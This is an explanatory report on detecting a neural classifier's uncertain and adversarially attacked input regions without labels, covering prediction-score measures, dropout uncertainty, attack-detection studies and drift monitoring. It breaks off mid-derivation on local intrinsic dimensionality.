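# Finding a Classifier's Uncertain and Attacked Regions Without Labels

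## What does it mean to find uncertain and attacked regions without labels?

Finding a classifier's uncertain and attacked regions without labels means identifying the kinds of input on which the classifier is unreliable when the data don't come with the correct answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example medical scans into healthy and diseased. It can make mistakes because an input fits two classes about equally well, because the input resembles nothing in the training data, or because someone has altered the input on purpose. With a labelled test set, researchers could compare the outputs with the true classes and count the mistakes. Most data that a classifier receives in use have no labels, so researchers look for signs of unreliability in the classifier's outputs and in how the data are distributed around each input.

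### Inputs, representations and prediction scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. If the colour values run from 0 to 1, the valid images fill a cube, and nearly all of the cube is noise that no camera would produce.

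The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass an input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from the list before it. An input's representation at a given layer is the list it produces there. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) divides the whole network into three steps: a feature extractor maps the input to a representation with fewer dimensions, a linear map turns the representation into one number per class, and a final function turns those numbers into probabilities. The distance between two inputs' representations is usually a better guide to whether they share a class than the distance between their pixels, since two photographs of frogs may have almost no pixels in common.

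The numbers that enter the last step are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The last step itself is usually the softmax function:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The result, $p_k(x)$, is the prediction score of class $k$ for input $x$. The scores are positive and sum to 1, and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, the scores depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 4.6 gives the higher-scoring class a score of 0.99, and a difference of 0.08 gives it 0.52. The formula does not account for how many training examples lay near $x$, so a wide gap between the logits produces a high score even if there were none.

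### Adversarial examples and adversarial regions

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that a person cannot tell apart. The network classifies the first correctly but gives a different answer for the second. The effect also occurs in text. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) reproduce a very negative film review that a trained model classifies as positive once a single "this" is replaced with "that".

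The usual definition is an optimisation problem, which Newen and Müller, in *Unsupervised DeepView*, take over from Szegedy and colleagues. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an image with $m$ values between 0 and 1, and $l$ a wrong class. The attacker looks for the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

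The quantity $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition $f(x+r)=l$ requires the attack to succeed, and the condition on $x+r$ keeps the result a valid image.

Attackers seldom find the exact minimum. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes the original attack as minimising a weighted sum of the length of the change and the network's loss for the class $l$, while searching for a weight that yields the smallest successful change. A looser definition accepts any changed input within a set distance $\epsilon$ of the original that the classifier assigns to a different class. The attacker may aim for a particular wrong class or accept any wrong class. Aiming for a particular one is harder and tends to need larger changes.

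*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the adversarial region as the connected region around an adversarial example in which all points fool the classifier in a similar way. "Connected" means that one can move between any two points in the region without leaving it. The region can lie in the input space or in the space of a layer's activations. Its typical shape is in dispute. Szegedy and colleagues, according to Ma, considered these regions low-probability pockets scattered densely through the space, while later work found evidence that they are contiguous, span many dimensions and lie close to the normal data.

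"Uncertain region" is the wider term. It covers any connected part of the input or representation space where the classifier's answers are unreliable, whatever the reason.

### Three sources of trouble

Classes may overlap. Some photographs are too blurred for anyone to tell whether they show a frog or a bird, and even the best possible classifier will often be wrong near such inputs. Researchers use the term aleatoric uncertainty for uncertainty that comes from randomness or class overlap in the data. More examples of the same kind do not remove it.

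A classifier may be uncertain in a region because the training set had few or no examples there. Many classifiers that differ in that region would have fitted the training set equally well, so the one that training produced is partly an accident. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the right model. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the common view that it is expected to shrink as more training data arrive. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may consider both fifty-fifty, but looking in a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

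A classifier may also make a confident error, which is a wrong prediction with a high score. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, that a modern network got wrong. It classed one as a typewriter keyboard with a score of 83 per cent and the other as a stone wall with a score of 88 per cent. Nobody had attacked either image. Unlike overlap and sparse data, which are causes, a confident error is a symptom that can result from sparse data, an attack or a defect in the model. It belongs on the list because the mistake can't be detected from the score.

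The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the two definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is measured, so the uncertainty was irreducible only while the set of features stayed fixed. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and argue that two terms are too few for all the quantities researchers use them to describe, so papers using the same term often measure different things. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty fits neither category. It constructs a case with no randomness in which no amount of data from the model's operating setting would help, but a single observation obtained another way would resolve the uncertainty. Collecting more pictures of the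 same sort therefore may not fix an uncertain region, even when randomness isn't the cause. The two terms are still useful as rough names for causes, and this report uses them only in that sense.

Sun and colleagues similarly sort the inputs that an uncertainty method flags into those that resemble no training example, those near the boundary between classes, and those that resemble examples the model has already misclassified. They identify the last two groups by comparing each new input with validation examples whose correct and predicted classes are both known, so this step requires labels.

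### Four inputs and their scores

To see how much we can learn from the prediction score alone, suppose a network classifies photographs as frogs or birds and receives four new images.

| Input | Where it lies | Answer and score | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deep inside the frog photographs | Frog, 0.99 | Correct |
| B | Between the two classes | Frog, 0.52 | Could be either |
| C | Far from all the data: an X-ray of a hand | Frog, 0.99 | Neither |
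| D | A frog photograph, slightly changed by an attacker | Bird, 0.97 | Wrong |

Flagging scores below 0.9, for example, catches only B. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would catch D too, but in a real data set it would also flag many correct answers with scores between 0.9 and 0.98. No threshold separates C from A, because their scores are the same.

Real networks can produce scores like C's. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, under a very mild condition, the score of some class approaches 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The proof requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are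 bounded. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem by adding an extra class, which standard networks lack, that receives the high score far from the training data.

D may look stranger, since the image has barely moved and yet lands well inside the wrong class. In two dimensions that would take a very crooked boundary, but in thousands of dimensions many small changes add up. Suppose a very simple network in which the difference between the two logits is a weighted sum of 3,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the original photograph has a difference of 4.6 in favour of "frog". An attacker who shifts every value by 0.027 in the harmful direction changes the difference by 3,000 × 0.1 × 0.027 = 8.1. The difference is then 3.5 in favour of "bird", a score of 0.97. A shift of 0.027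 is about 7 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The experiments in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) allowed attacks of up to 8 or 16 steps.

C and D differ from A in their surroundings, so a search without labels has to examine these when the scores no longer help. One measure of a point's surroundings is local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point.

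### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers on this subject use "unsupervised" in two senses. In the first, which Newen and Müller use, a method never sees the true classes of the data it examines. Their procedure takes in the data, the model's prediction scores and the local intrinsic dimensionality of each point. They use the true classes only afterwards, to check whether the points it flagged were really bad.

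In the other sense, a method works without attack labels, so it never sees examples marked as attacked. Reviews of attack detection, including the one by Aldahdooh and colleagues, call a detector supervised if it trains on adversarial examples and unsupervised if it trains only on normal data. Mizrahi and colleagues call their detector unsupervised for this reason. They attach small auxiliary networks to the layers of a trained classifier and train these networks to cluster each class's representations around a common centre, so that an attacked image can be detected by its distance from the centres. In general, the groups can be classes or stand-in identities. The training uses no attacked images, though it may use class labels.

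Whether a method needs class labels is independent of whether it needs attack labels. Ma and colleagues compute local intrinsic dimensionality from distances alone, without class labels, but then train their detector on normal images, noisy images and images they have attacked themselves. By the reviewers' definition, that detector is supervised. A method without attack labels may recognise attacks nobody has thought of yet, though it must assume that its training data are clean. Doing without class labels lets one apply a method to whatever data come in.

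In both cases, the classifier has usually been trained on labelled examples. This is true of nearly all the classifiers examined here, including the nine that Mizrahi and colleagues trained. Newen and Müller write of "unsupervised models", but they tested their method on a CIFAR-10 network from earlier, supervised work and on a second network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Both networks output scores for known classes. The method therefore uses information from the labels through these scores, and its success in such tests does not show that it would work on a model trained without any labels.

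Newen and Müller also choose not to distinguish attacks from other confident errors. They point out that in practice it is very hard to tell whether an image is a slightly altered copy of another, especially when the original is not in the training data. This matters little to someone deciding whether to trust a classifier, because both kinds of mistake are dangerous, but a security team could not use their approach to find out whether an attack is under way.

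### Why regions and not single inputs

Unlike a flag on a single input, a region also covers future inputs, so it is useful for decisions about the classifier as a whole.

One such decision is which examples a person should label next, a practice called active learning. A hundred flagged images from the same small region may improve the network little more than the first ten would, so it helps to know how the flagged images group together and spread the labelling across the groups. Unreliable inputs are normally a small share of the total, so labelling at random would find few of them. However, a class with very few examples can look like an uncertain region just because it is small.

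How to repair the classifier depends on the kind of region. For inputs unlike anything in the training data, Sun and colleagues recommend adding new labelled examples from that part of the input space. Near a boundary between classes, training the existing model further may be enough. Where the model keeps making mistakes away from any boundary, they expect only a different representation or training set to help.

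Regions can also trigger warnings while the classifier is in use. Hein and colleagues suggest that when the classifier should not be confident about an input, a car should consult its other sensors, or a diagnostic system should ask a doctor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention the reject option, where the classifier withholds its answer. These uses depend on the region being real. Two flagged images are evidence of a problem only at those two points. We can infer that the inputs between them are also unreliable, but testing this requires new inputs from that space.

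## What do a model's prediction scores reveal, and when do they mislead?

A classifier's prediction scores are the easiest evidence of its reliability to get, since the network computes them for every input without needing labels. To rank inputs from most to least doubtful, a researcher has to reduce each list of scores to a single number, usually the maximum score, the margin or the entropy. These measures always rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are ten.

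### Maximum score, margin and entropy

The maximum score, $\max_k p_k(x)$, is the score of the class the classifier chooses. With $K$ classes, it is at least $1/K$, so it is 0.1 when ten classes all score equally.

The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. It is 0 when two classes tie for the highest score and close to 1 when one class has nearly all of the total score.

Entropy takes all the classes into account:

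$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\ln p_k(x)$$

A class with a score of 0 adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one class has a score of 1, and it is largest, at $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes have the same score. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so the largest value for ten classes is 2.30 nats.

Suppose a ten-class network receives two inputs. For the first, two classes tie for the highest score. For the second, one class clearly scores highest, and the other nine split the rest of the score evenly.

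| Input | Scores | Maximum score | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0.5, 0.5 and eight zeros | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Spread out | 0.5 and nine scores of 0.0556 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.79 |

Suppose one input scores 0.5 on each of two classes, and another scores 0.5 on one class with the rest spread evenly over nine others. Their maximum scores are equal, so that measure can't separate them. The margin, which is the gap between the top two scores, ranks the tied input as more uncertain, because the slightest change in its scores could change the answer. Entropy ranks the spread-out input as more uncertain. Its nine lower-scoring classes contribute 0.5 × ln 18 = 1.45 nats and its leading class adds 0.35, while the tied input's total entropy is 0.69 nats.

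The margin is a good guide for choosing which images to label when the goal is to sharpen the boundary between two classes. Entropy suits a search for inputs that fit no class, provided the network spreads its scores across the classes for such inputs, which it often doesn't.

With two classes, a single number $p$ determines both scores. If $p$ is the higher score, the margin is $2p-1$, and the entropy falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1. Any threshold on the top score, the margin or the entropy therefore has an exact equivalent on the other two. In the frog-and-bird example, the ambiguous photograph B has a margin of 0.04 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. The X-ray C has a margin of 0.98 and an entropy of 0.06 nats, the same as the correctly classified frog A. The attacked photograph D, with a margin of 0.94 and an entropy of 0.13 nats, is still much closer to A than to B. Switching from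 one measure to another therefore doesn't make C or D easier to detect.

Without labels, the three scores can at best rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. None of them is the probability of a mistake. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked, on labelled data of the same kind, that about 90% of answers with that score are right.

### Running the network more than once

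A score of 0.5 can come from two overlapping classes or from a network that had too little data to separate them, and a single set of scores cannot show which. Researchers therefore run the network several times on the same input, changing something slightly each time, and measure how much the scores vary.

The best-known version uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step. Engineers normally leave all the units on after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they keep switching units off at random while the network is in use, so each run passes the input through a slightly different network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, justify this with a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that a network trained with dropout approximates a Bayesian model, in which disagreement among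 many candidate functions measures uncertainty. Feinman's team ran each input 50 times, computed the variance of each class's score across the runs, and averaged these variances over the classes.

Suppose four dropout runs on one photograph give "frog" scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, and four runs on another photograph give 0.5 every time. Both average 0.5, so the averaged scores are identical. The runs themselves are very different, and for a single class the following identity brings this out:

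$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t) \;+\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t-\bar p)^2$$

Here $p_t$ is the score in run $t$, $T$ is the number of runs and $\bar p$ is the average score. The left side is 0.25 for both photographs. The first term on the right is large when the scores in individual runs are near 0.5, and researchers interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is large when the scores vary widely between runs, and researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty. The two terms are 0.155 and 0.095 for the photograph with the changing scores, and 0.25 and 0 for the steady one. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) uses both terms, their ratio and the entropy of the averaged scores as four separate measures.

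Mutual information makes a similar division with entropies. It is the entropy of the averaged scores minus the average entropy of the individual runs. This is 0.69 − 0.48 = 0.21 nats for the photograph with changing scores and 0 for the steady one.

Another method changes the input instead of the network. Its basic form applies to two classes. The researcher treats every input as if it belonged to the same class and computes whether each input value would have to increase or decrease to raise the network's loss for that class. The network then processes copies of the input shifted by small amounts forwards and backwards along this direction, and the mutual information over the copies serves as the uncertainty. Small shifts move an input near the boundary across it, so its scores vary a lot.

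In the simple 3,000-pixel network of the earlier example, moving every pixel by 0.001 along the chosen direction changes the logit difference by 0.3. Photograph B's "frog" score would swing between 0.45 and 0.59, enough to change the network's answer. The attacked photograph D's "bird" score would only move between 0.96 and 0.98, which would not raise suspicion. In a network this simple, the size of the swing depends only on the score, so the method adds no new information. In a deep network, the scores change faster in some places than in others, so the swing can provide information that the score doesn't.

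Where classes overlap, moving the input can reveal errors that dropout misses. Dropout shifts the boundary only a little, so an input some way inside the wrong class may get the same wrong answer in every run. Shifting the input itself can move it back across the boundary. However, this method also flags many correct answers in the overlap, and neither method detects an error when the input is deep inside the wrong class.

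### When attacks lower the uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues tested dropout uncertainty on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They attacked only test images that the networks had classified correctly. For each attacked image, they also made a copy of the original with random noise of similar size, to check that the measure did not respond to every disturbance. Then they counted how often an attacked image had higher uncertainty than its original.

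| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Many steps, stopped at the first wrong answer | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many steps, continued well past the first wrong answer | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Selected pixels (JSMA) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the network was more uncertain about only 4 per cent of the images from the continued attack than about the originals. For all or nearly all of the rest, it was more certain of its wrong answer than it had been of the right one. When the same procedure stopped at the first wrong answer, the network became more uncertain about 83.4 per cent of the images. At that point an image has only just crossed the boundary, and small changes to the network still alter the result. Further steps move the image into the interior of the wrong class, where such changes no longer alter it. Dropout uncertainty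 therefore indicates that an image is near a boundary, but an attacked image may not be near one.

Feinman and colleagues paired dropout with a second measure, the density of training images around an input. They compared the input's representation in the last hidden layer with that of every training image in the predicted class, and added up a quantity that shrinks with distance. Density worked best in the continued attack on CIFAR-10, where dropout failed. It was lower for 98.8 per cent of the attacked images than for their originals. Ma and colleagues tested another measure of an input's surroundings, local intrinsic dimensionality, against dropout uncertainty.

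They then combined the two measures in a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Researchers usually grade such a detector by the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The combined detector reached 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, with noisy images counted as harmless.

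Feinman and colleagues call their approach oblivious to the attack algorithm, which is true of the two measures but not of the combined detector. They fitted the detector's regression to training images that they had attacked with the same kinds of attack as in the test, so it needed attack labels. The density measure needs class labels because it uses the training images of one class. Only dropout uncertainty needs no labels beyond those used to train the classifier, and it failed on the continued attack. The networks were also small by later standards, and the one for CIFAR-10 classified 82.6 per cent of the normal images correctly.

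Tuna and colleagues traced the same effect by gradually strengthening an attack. On a sample image, uncertainty rose with the size of the change, came close to its maximum where the network began to misclassify it, and fell as the change grew larger. They call the range around this switch the low-confidence window and the range beyond it the high-confidence window. Uncertainty is informative only in the low-confidence window, because beyond it the network confidently predicts the wrong class and the attacked image looks as safe as any other.

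The same pattern appeared across whole test sets. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the epistemic part of the dropout uncertainty separated images under the many-step attack from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93 when each pixel could change by up to 0.12. When each pixel could change by up to 0.30, the AUC was 0.60. The AUC for the entropy of the averaged scores fell from 0.94 to 0.64. The stronger attack was harder to detect with either measure, although its larger changes are easier for a person to see.

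The Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change just sufficient to alter the classifier's prediction, does not produce this pattern. Against it, the epistemic part had an AUC of 0.97 at the lower limit on the size of a change and 0.98 at the higher one. Raising the limit makes little difference when an attack doesn't need larger changes.

Tuna and colleagues added a "closeness score" to cover the high-confidence window. They trained a second, smaller network to predict the true class of clean, noisy and attacked training images from the classifier's last hidden layer activations. For a new image, the closeness score is the score the second network gives to the class the classifier chose. If the classifier predicts "bird" and the second network gives "bird" a score near zero, the image is suspect. On MNIST under the many-step attack, the closeness score's AUC rose from 0.77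 to 0.98 as the changes to the images grew, while the uncertainty measures declined. All the measures combined reached 0.96 and 0.99. Training the second network requires true classes and attacked images, so the closeness score can't be used without both.

The CIFAR-10 results are harder to reconcile. Tuna and colleagues found no decline, as the AUC of the epistemic part rose from 0.82 to 0.89 when they doubled the permitted change from 0.02 to 0.04. Feinman and colleagues had seen almost the opposite on the same data set with changes of a similar overall length. The two studies used different networks and made different comparisons. Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its own original, while Tuna and colleagues pooled all images. Tuna and colleagues also passed their measures to a logistic regression, which can learn to treat low uncertainty as a sign of an attack, so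 a high AUC does not prove that the attacked images were more uncertain. Together, the two studies support the conclusion that strong attacks can lower dropout uncertainty, and that whether they do so depends on the attack, the data and probably the network.

### Sorting the flagged inputs by cause

An uncertainty measure gives a number without a reason. The sorting procedure of Sun and colleagues is called DAUC (short for density-based approach for uncertainty categorization), and its three groups are outliers, boundary cases and in-distribution errors, the last being inputs that resemble earlier mistakes. It works with densities in the space of representations, much as Feinman and colleagues do:

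$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tilde x \in D} \kappa\big(g(x), g(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the representation of $x$, $D$ is a set of stored examples, and $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function that is large when two representations are close together. The outlier score is $1/p(x \mid D_{\text{train}})$. An input is an outlier if its density is lower than every training example's. This step needs the training inputs but not their classes.

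The other two scores use a validation set, examples held back from training whose true classes are known. Let $P_{a,b}(x)$ be the density of $x$ among the validation examples that truly belong to class $a$ and that the model assigned to class $b$. If the model assigns $x$ to class $\hat c$, its boundary score and its error score are

$$T_{\text{boundary}}(x) = \sum_{c \ne \hat c} P_{c,c}(x), \qquad T_{\text{error}}(x) = \sum_{c \ne \hat c} P_{c,\hat c}(x).$$

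If the model labels a photograph as a frog, the boundary score is high when the photograph lies near bird photographs that the model classified correctly, and the error score is high when it lies near bird photographs that the model misclassified as frogs. Both scores can be high for the same input. Sun and colleagues set the error score's threshold so that the share of validation examples above it equals the share that the model misclassified. Flagged inputs whose scores exceed no threshold go into a remainder group, and the model may have classified some of these correctly.

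Sun and colleagues tested the sorting on Dirty-MNIST, a collection of ordinary digits and artificial ambiguous ones, with 1,000 pictures of clothing as outliers among the 11,000 test images. DAUC found all the outliers and flagged no other images as outliers. Its precision and recall were both about 0.96 for boundary cases, and 0.92 and 0.93 for in-distribution errors. Clothes are easy to tell from digits, so the perfect result is weak evidence that DAUC would find subtler outliers. For the errors, they used a test set in which the model had misclassified exactly half of the images. If the model were wrong on 5 per cent of inputs and DAUC made mistakes at the same rates, precision would drop from 0.92 to about 0.37, because correctly classified inputs would far outnumber errors and make up most of those flagged.

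Without a labelled validation set, DAUC can still find outliers, but it cannot tell a boundary case from a repeated mistake.

Sun and colleagues also used DAUC to compare three ways of estimating uncertainty: Monte Carlo dropout, Bayesian neural networks, and a deep ensemble, which measures the disagreement among separately trained networks. The 5 per cent of inputs that the ensemble rated most uncertain were almost all outliers. Dropout was poor at flagging outliers and placed some of the clothing pictures among its most certain inputs. Reviewers who use different methods to select the most uncertain 5 per cent may therefore see different kinds of problem.

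### Certainty far from the data

A method based on disagreement can be most certain about pictures that resemble nothing in its training set, partly because of an effect that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Once an input has moved far enough out in a fixed direction, the differences between logits usually grow in proportion to distance. If the difference between two classes is 0.5 at distance 1 and 5 at distance 10, the higher score rises from 0.62 to 0.99. As the maximum score approaches 1, the margin also approaches 1 and the entropy approaches 0, so all three measures of a single set of scores fail together.

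Dropout also fails, even though it compares several networks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to saturation, in which an extreme input can push the network so far towards one answer that it gives this answer even with some units switched off. Suppose ten units each add 0.05 to the logit difference at distance 1, and their contributions grow in proportion to distance. If one run switches off three units and another switches off seven, the differences are 0.35 and 0.15, and the scores are 0.59 and 0.54. At distance 40, the differences are 14 and 6, and both scores exceed 0.997. The runs' logits differ more than before, but the softmax makes their scores nearly equal.

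Dropout variance would instead be high if some units favoured one class and some the other, because switching off certain units could then reverse the answer. Separately trained networks are more likely to differ in this way, because nothing in their training makes them extend their boundaries identically into regions without data. This fits the ensemble's better performance, but one experiment with digits and clothes is weak evidence for a general ranking.

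### Watching the uncertain band over time

Scores that are unreliable for single inputs can still be useful in bulk. If a classifier normally finds one input in ten doubtful and this week finds one in five doubtful, something has probably changed, even if nobody can say which answers are wrong. Researchers call a change over time in the data, or in how the inputs relate to their classes, concept drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, proposed to detect it by tracking the margin density, the share of unlabelled inputs that fall in the classifier's uncertain band:

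$$MD = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} S(x), \qquad S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |p_{+}(x) - p_{-}(x)| \le \theta_{\text{margin}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$X$ is a set of unlabelled inputs, and $p_{+}(x)$ and $p_{-}(x)$ are the scores of the two classes. The margin defined above is the absolute difference between these scores. At the usual setting of $\theta_{\text{margin}} = 0.5$, the band contains every input whose maximum score is 0.75 or less.

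A support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap, has such a band by construction. Training a linear machine produces a function $w \cdot x + b$ that is 0 on the boundary, and the band consists of the inputs where its absolute value is at most 1. For classifiers that output only a class, such as decision trees, Sethi and Kantardzic train an ensemble of 20 trees, each on a random half of the input's features, and use the trees' averaged votes as scores. Because the trees use different features, a drift that affects some of the informative features makes the trees that rely on them disagree with the others, and more inputs land in the band.

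In use, the margin density is a running average. After each new input $x_t$, the program computes

$$MD_t = \lambda\, MD_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,S(x_t), \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N},$$

where $N$ sets how many recent inputs carry most of the weight. It raises an alarm when

$$|MD_t - MD_{\text{ref}}| > \theta\,\sigma_{\text{ref}}.$$

$MD_{\text{ref}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the margin density over repeated splits of the original training data. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest a sensitivity $\theta$ between 0 and 3 and used 2 in their experiments. Suppose the reference value is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and $N$ is 500. With $\theta = 2$, the alarm limits are 0.06 and 0.14. If the share of inputs in the band suddenly doubles to 0.20, the running average passes 0.14 after about 255 inputs. The rule also raises an alarm when the average falls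 below the lower limit, because drift can move inputs out of a band that used to contain many.

When an alarm suggests drift, the program asks a person to label the next batch of inputs. If accuracy has dropped by more than $\theta$ standard deviations, the program confirms the drift and retrains the classifier. It needs labels for confirmation and retraining, but not for the monitoring that raises the alarm.

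In a controlled test, Sethi and Kantardzic shuffled some of the features of one class in the second half of each of six data sets. Shuffling the most informative quarter of the features lowered the accuracy, and both versions of margin density detected this in all six sets, with one false alarm each. Shuffling the least informative quarter hardly affected the accuracy, and neither version raised an alarm. A detector that compared feature distributions without using the classifier raised 12 alarms over these changes.

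They also tried four security data sets with uncontrolled drift. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a classifier that is never retrained, one whose accuracy a person checks on every input, and the support vector machine with margin density.

| Data | Never retrained | Every input labelled | Margin density | Share of inputs labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 57.5 | 90.6 | 87.3 | 18.9 |
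| SpamAssassin | 67.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 12.6 |
| Phishing pages | 86.9 | 92.9 | 91.7 | 5.3 |
| Network intrusion | 79.6 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 7.9 |

Margin density stayed within about three points of full labelling while using labels for 11 per cent of the inputs on average. It raised two false alarms across the four sets, compared with seven for the detector based on feature distributions. These tests all used two-class tasks and older kinds of classifier, so the results may not carry over to large image networks.

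Margin density can miss changes far from the boundary, just as prediction scores can for single inputs. In a synthetic test, Sethi and Kantardzic moved all the data at once to places away from the boundary. The error rate rose by 50 percentage points, while the support vector machine's margin density changed by 0.05 and the ensemble's did not change. They consider such a drastic shift rare in practice and recommend specialised novelty detectors for it. The method also depends on a classifier that spreads its weight over many features. With a logistic regression that relied on only a few, the method missed the drift in the phishing data altogether, and accuracy was no better than without retraining.

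An attacker causes drift of a particular kind, since the new inputs are chosen to suit the classifier that is in place. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, adapted the measure to this case. Their adversarial margin density counts only attacks that have succeeded:

$$AMD = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} S(x)$$

$A$ is the set of malicious inputs that the deployed classifier accepted as legitimate. $S(x)$ marks the uncertain band of an ensemble trained on the original data, here 50 linear support vector machines that each use half of the features. For example, if both the wording and the sender's address are informative to a spam filter, a message with innocent wording and a suspicious address may get past the filter, but it falls in the band because the members of the ensemble will disagree about it. A message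 that looks innocent in both respects falls outside the band.

A high value therefore means that the attackers have imitated only some of the traits that distinguish legitimate inputs, so the defender has a good chance of noticing the attack without labels and retraining against it. A low value means that the successful attacks closely resemble legitimate data. Sethi and colleagues use the measure to compare classifier designs before deploying one. It has no alarm rule and can't be used to find attacks, because computing it requires already knowing which inputs were attacks.

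### Uncertainty as a target

Most of the results above come from attacks that tried only to change the classifier's answer. An attacker who expects the defender to check the classifier's uncertainty can manipulate that too. Such an attack may make a wrong answer look certain, so that it passes the check, or make correct answers look doubtful, so that people review them needlessly. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that an attacker could exploit an oversensitive drift detector in this way to raise the defender's labeling costs. Tuna and colleagues cite existing attacks that use a network's uncertainty to construct adversarial examples.

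Margin density is vulnerable to the same problem. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) concede that their earlier method treats drift as independent of the classifier, and that an attacker who has studied the system can evade or mislead it. They propose a replacement designed to anticipate attacks. They report that, on streams with simulated attacks, it detected drifts that conventional methods with partial labelling missed, and needed labels for less than 6 per cent of the data on average. Simulated attackers do only what the simulation's designers thought of, so these results may overstate how well the new method detects an attacker who adapts to it.

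## How can the spacing of nearby data reveal an attacked input?

Even when an attacked image has a high prediction score, like the altered frog photograph, its distances to neighbouring data may be unusual. Feinman and colleagues used such distances to estimate density, which measures how crowded the image's surroundings are. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, regardless of how crowded the surroundings are.

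### From the volume of a ball to a dimension

Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $m$ dimensions the volume grows in proportion to $r^m$, so two radii and two volumes are enough to work out $m$:

$$\frac{V_2}{V_1} = \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{\ln(V_2/V_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}$$

With data, we count points instead of measuring volume. Suppose points are spread evenly over a sheet of paper hanging in a room. Each point has three coordinates, but doubling the radius around one of them takes in about four times as many points, so the formula gives a dimension of 2. Researchers call such a surface a manifold, and often assume that real data lie on or near manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, but similar photographs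 probably differ from it in far fewer ways.

Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of the input $x$. Putting $F$ in place of the volume, and comparing $r$ with the slightly larger radius $(1+\epsilon)r$, gives

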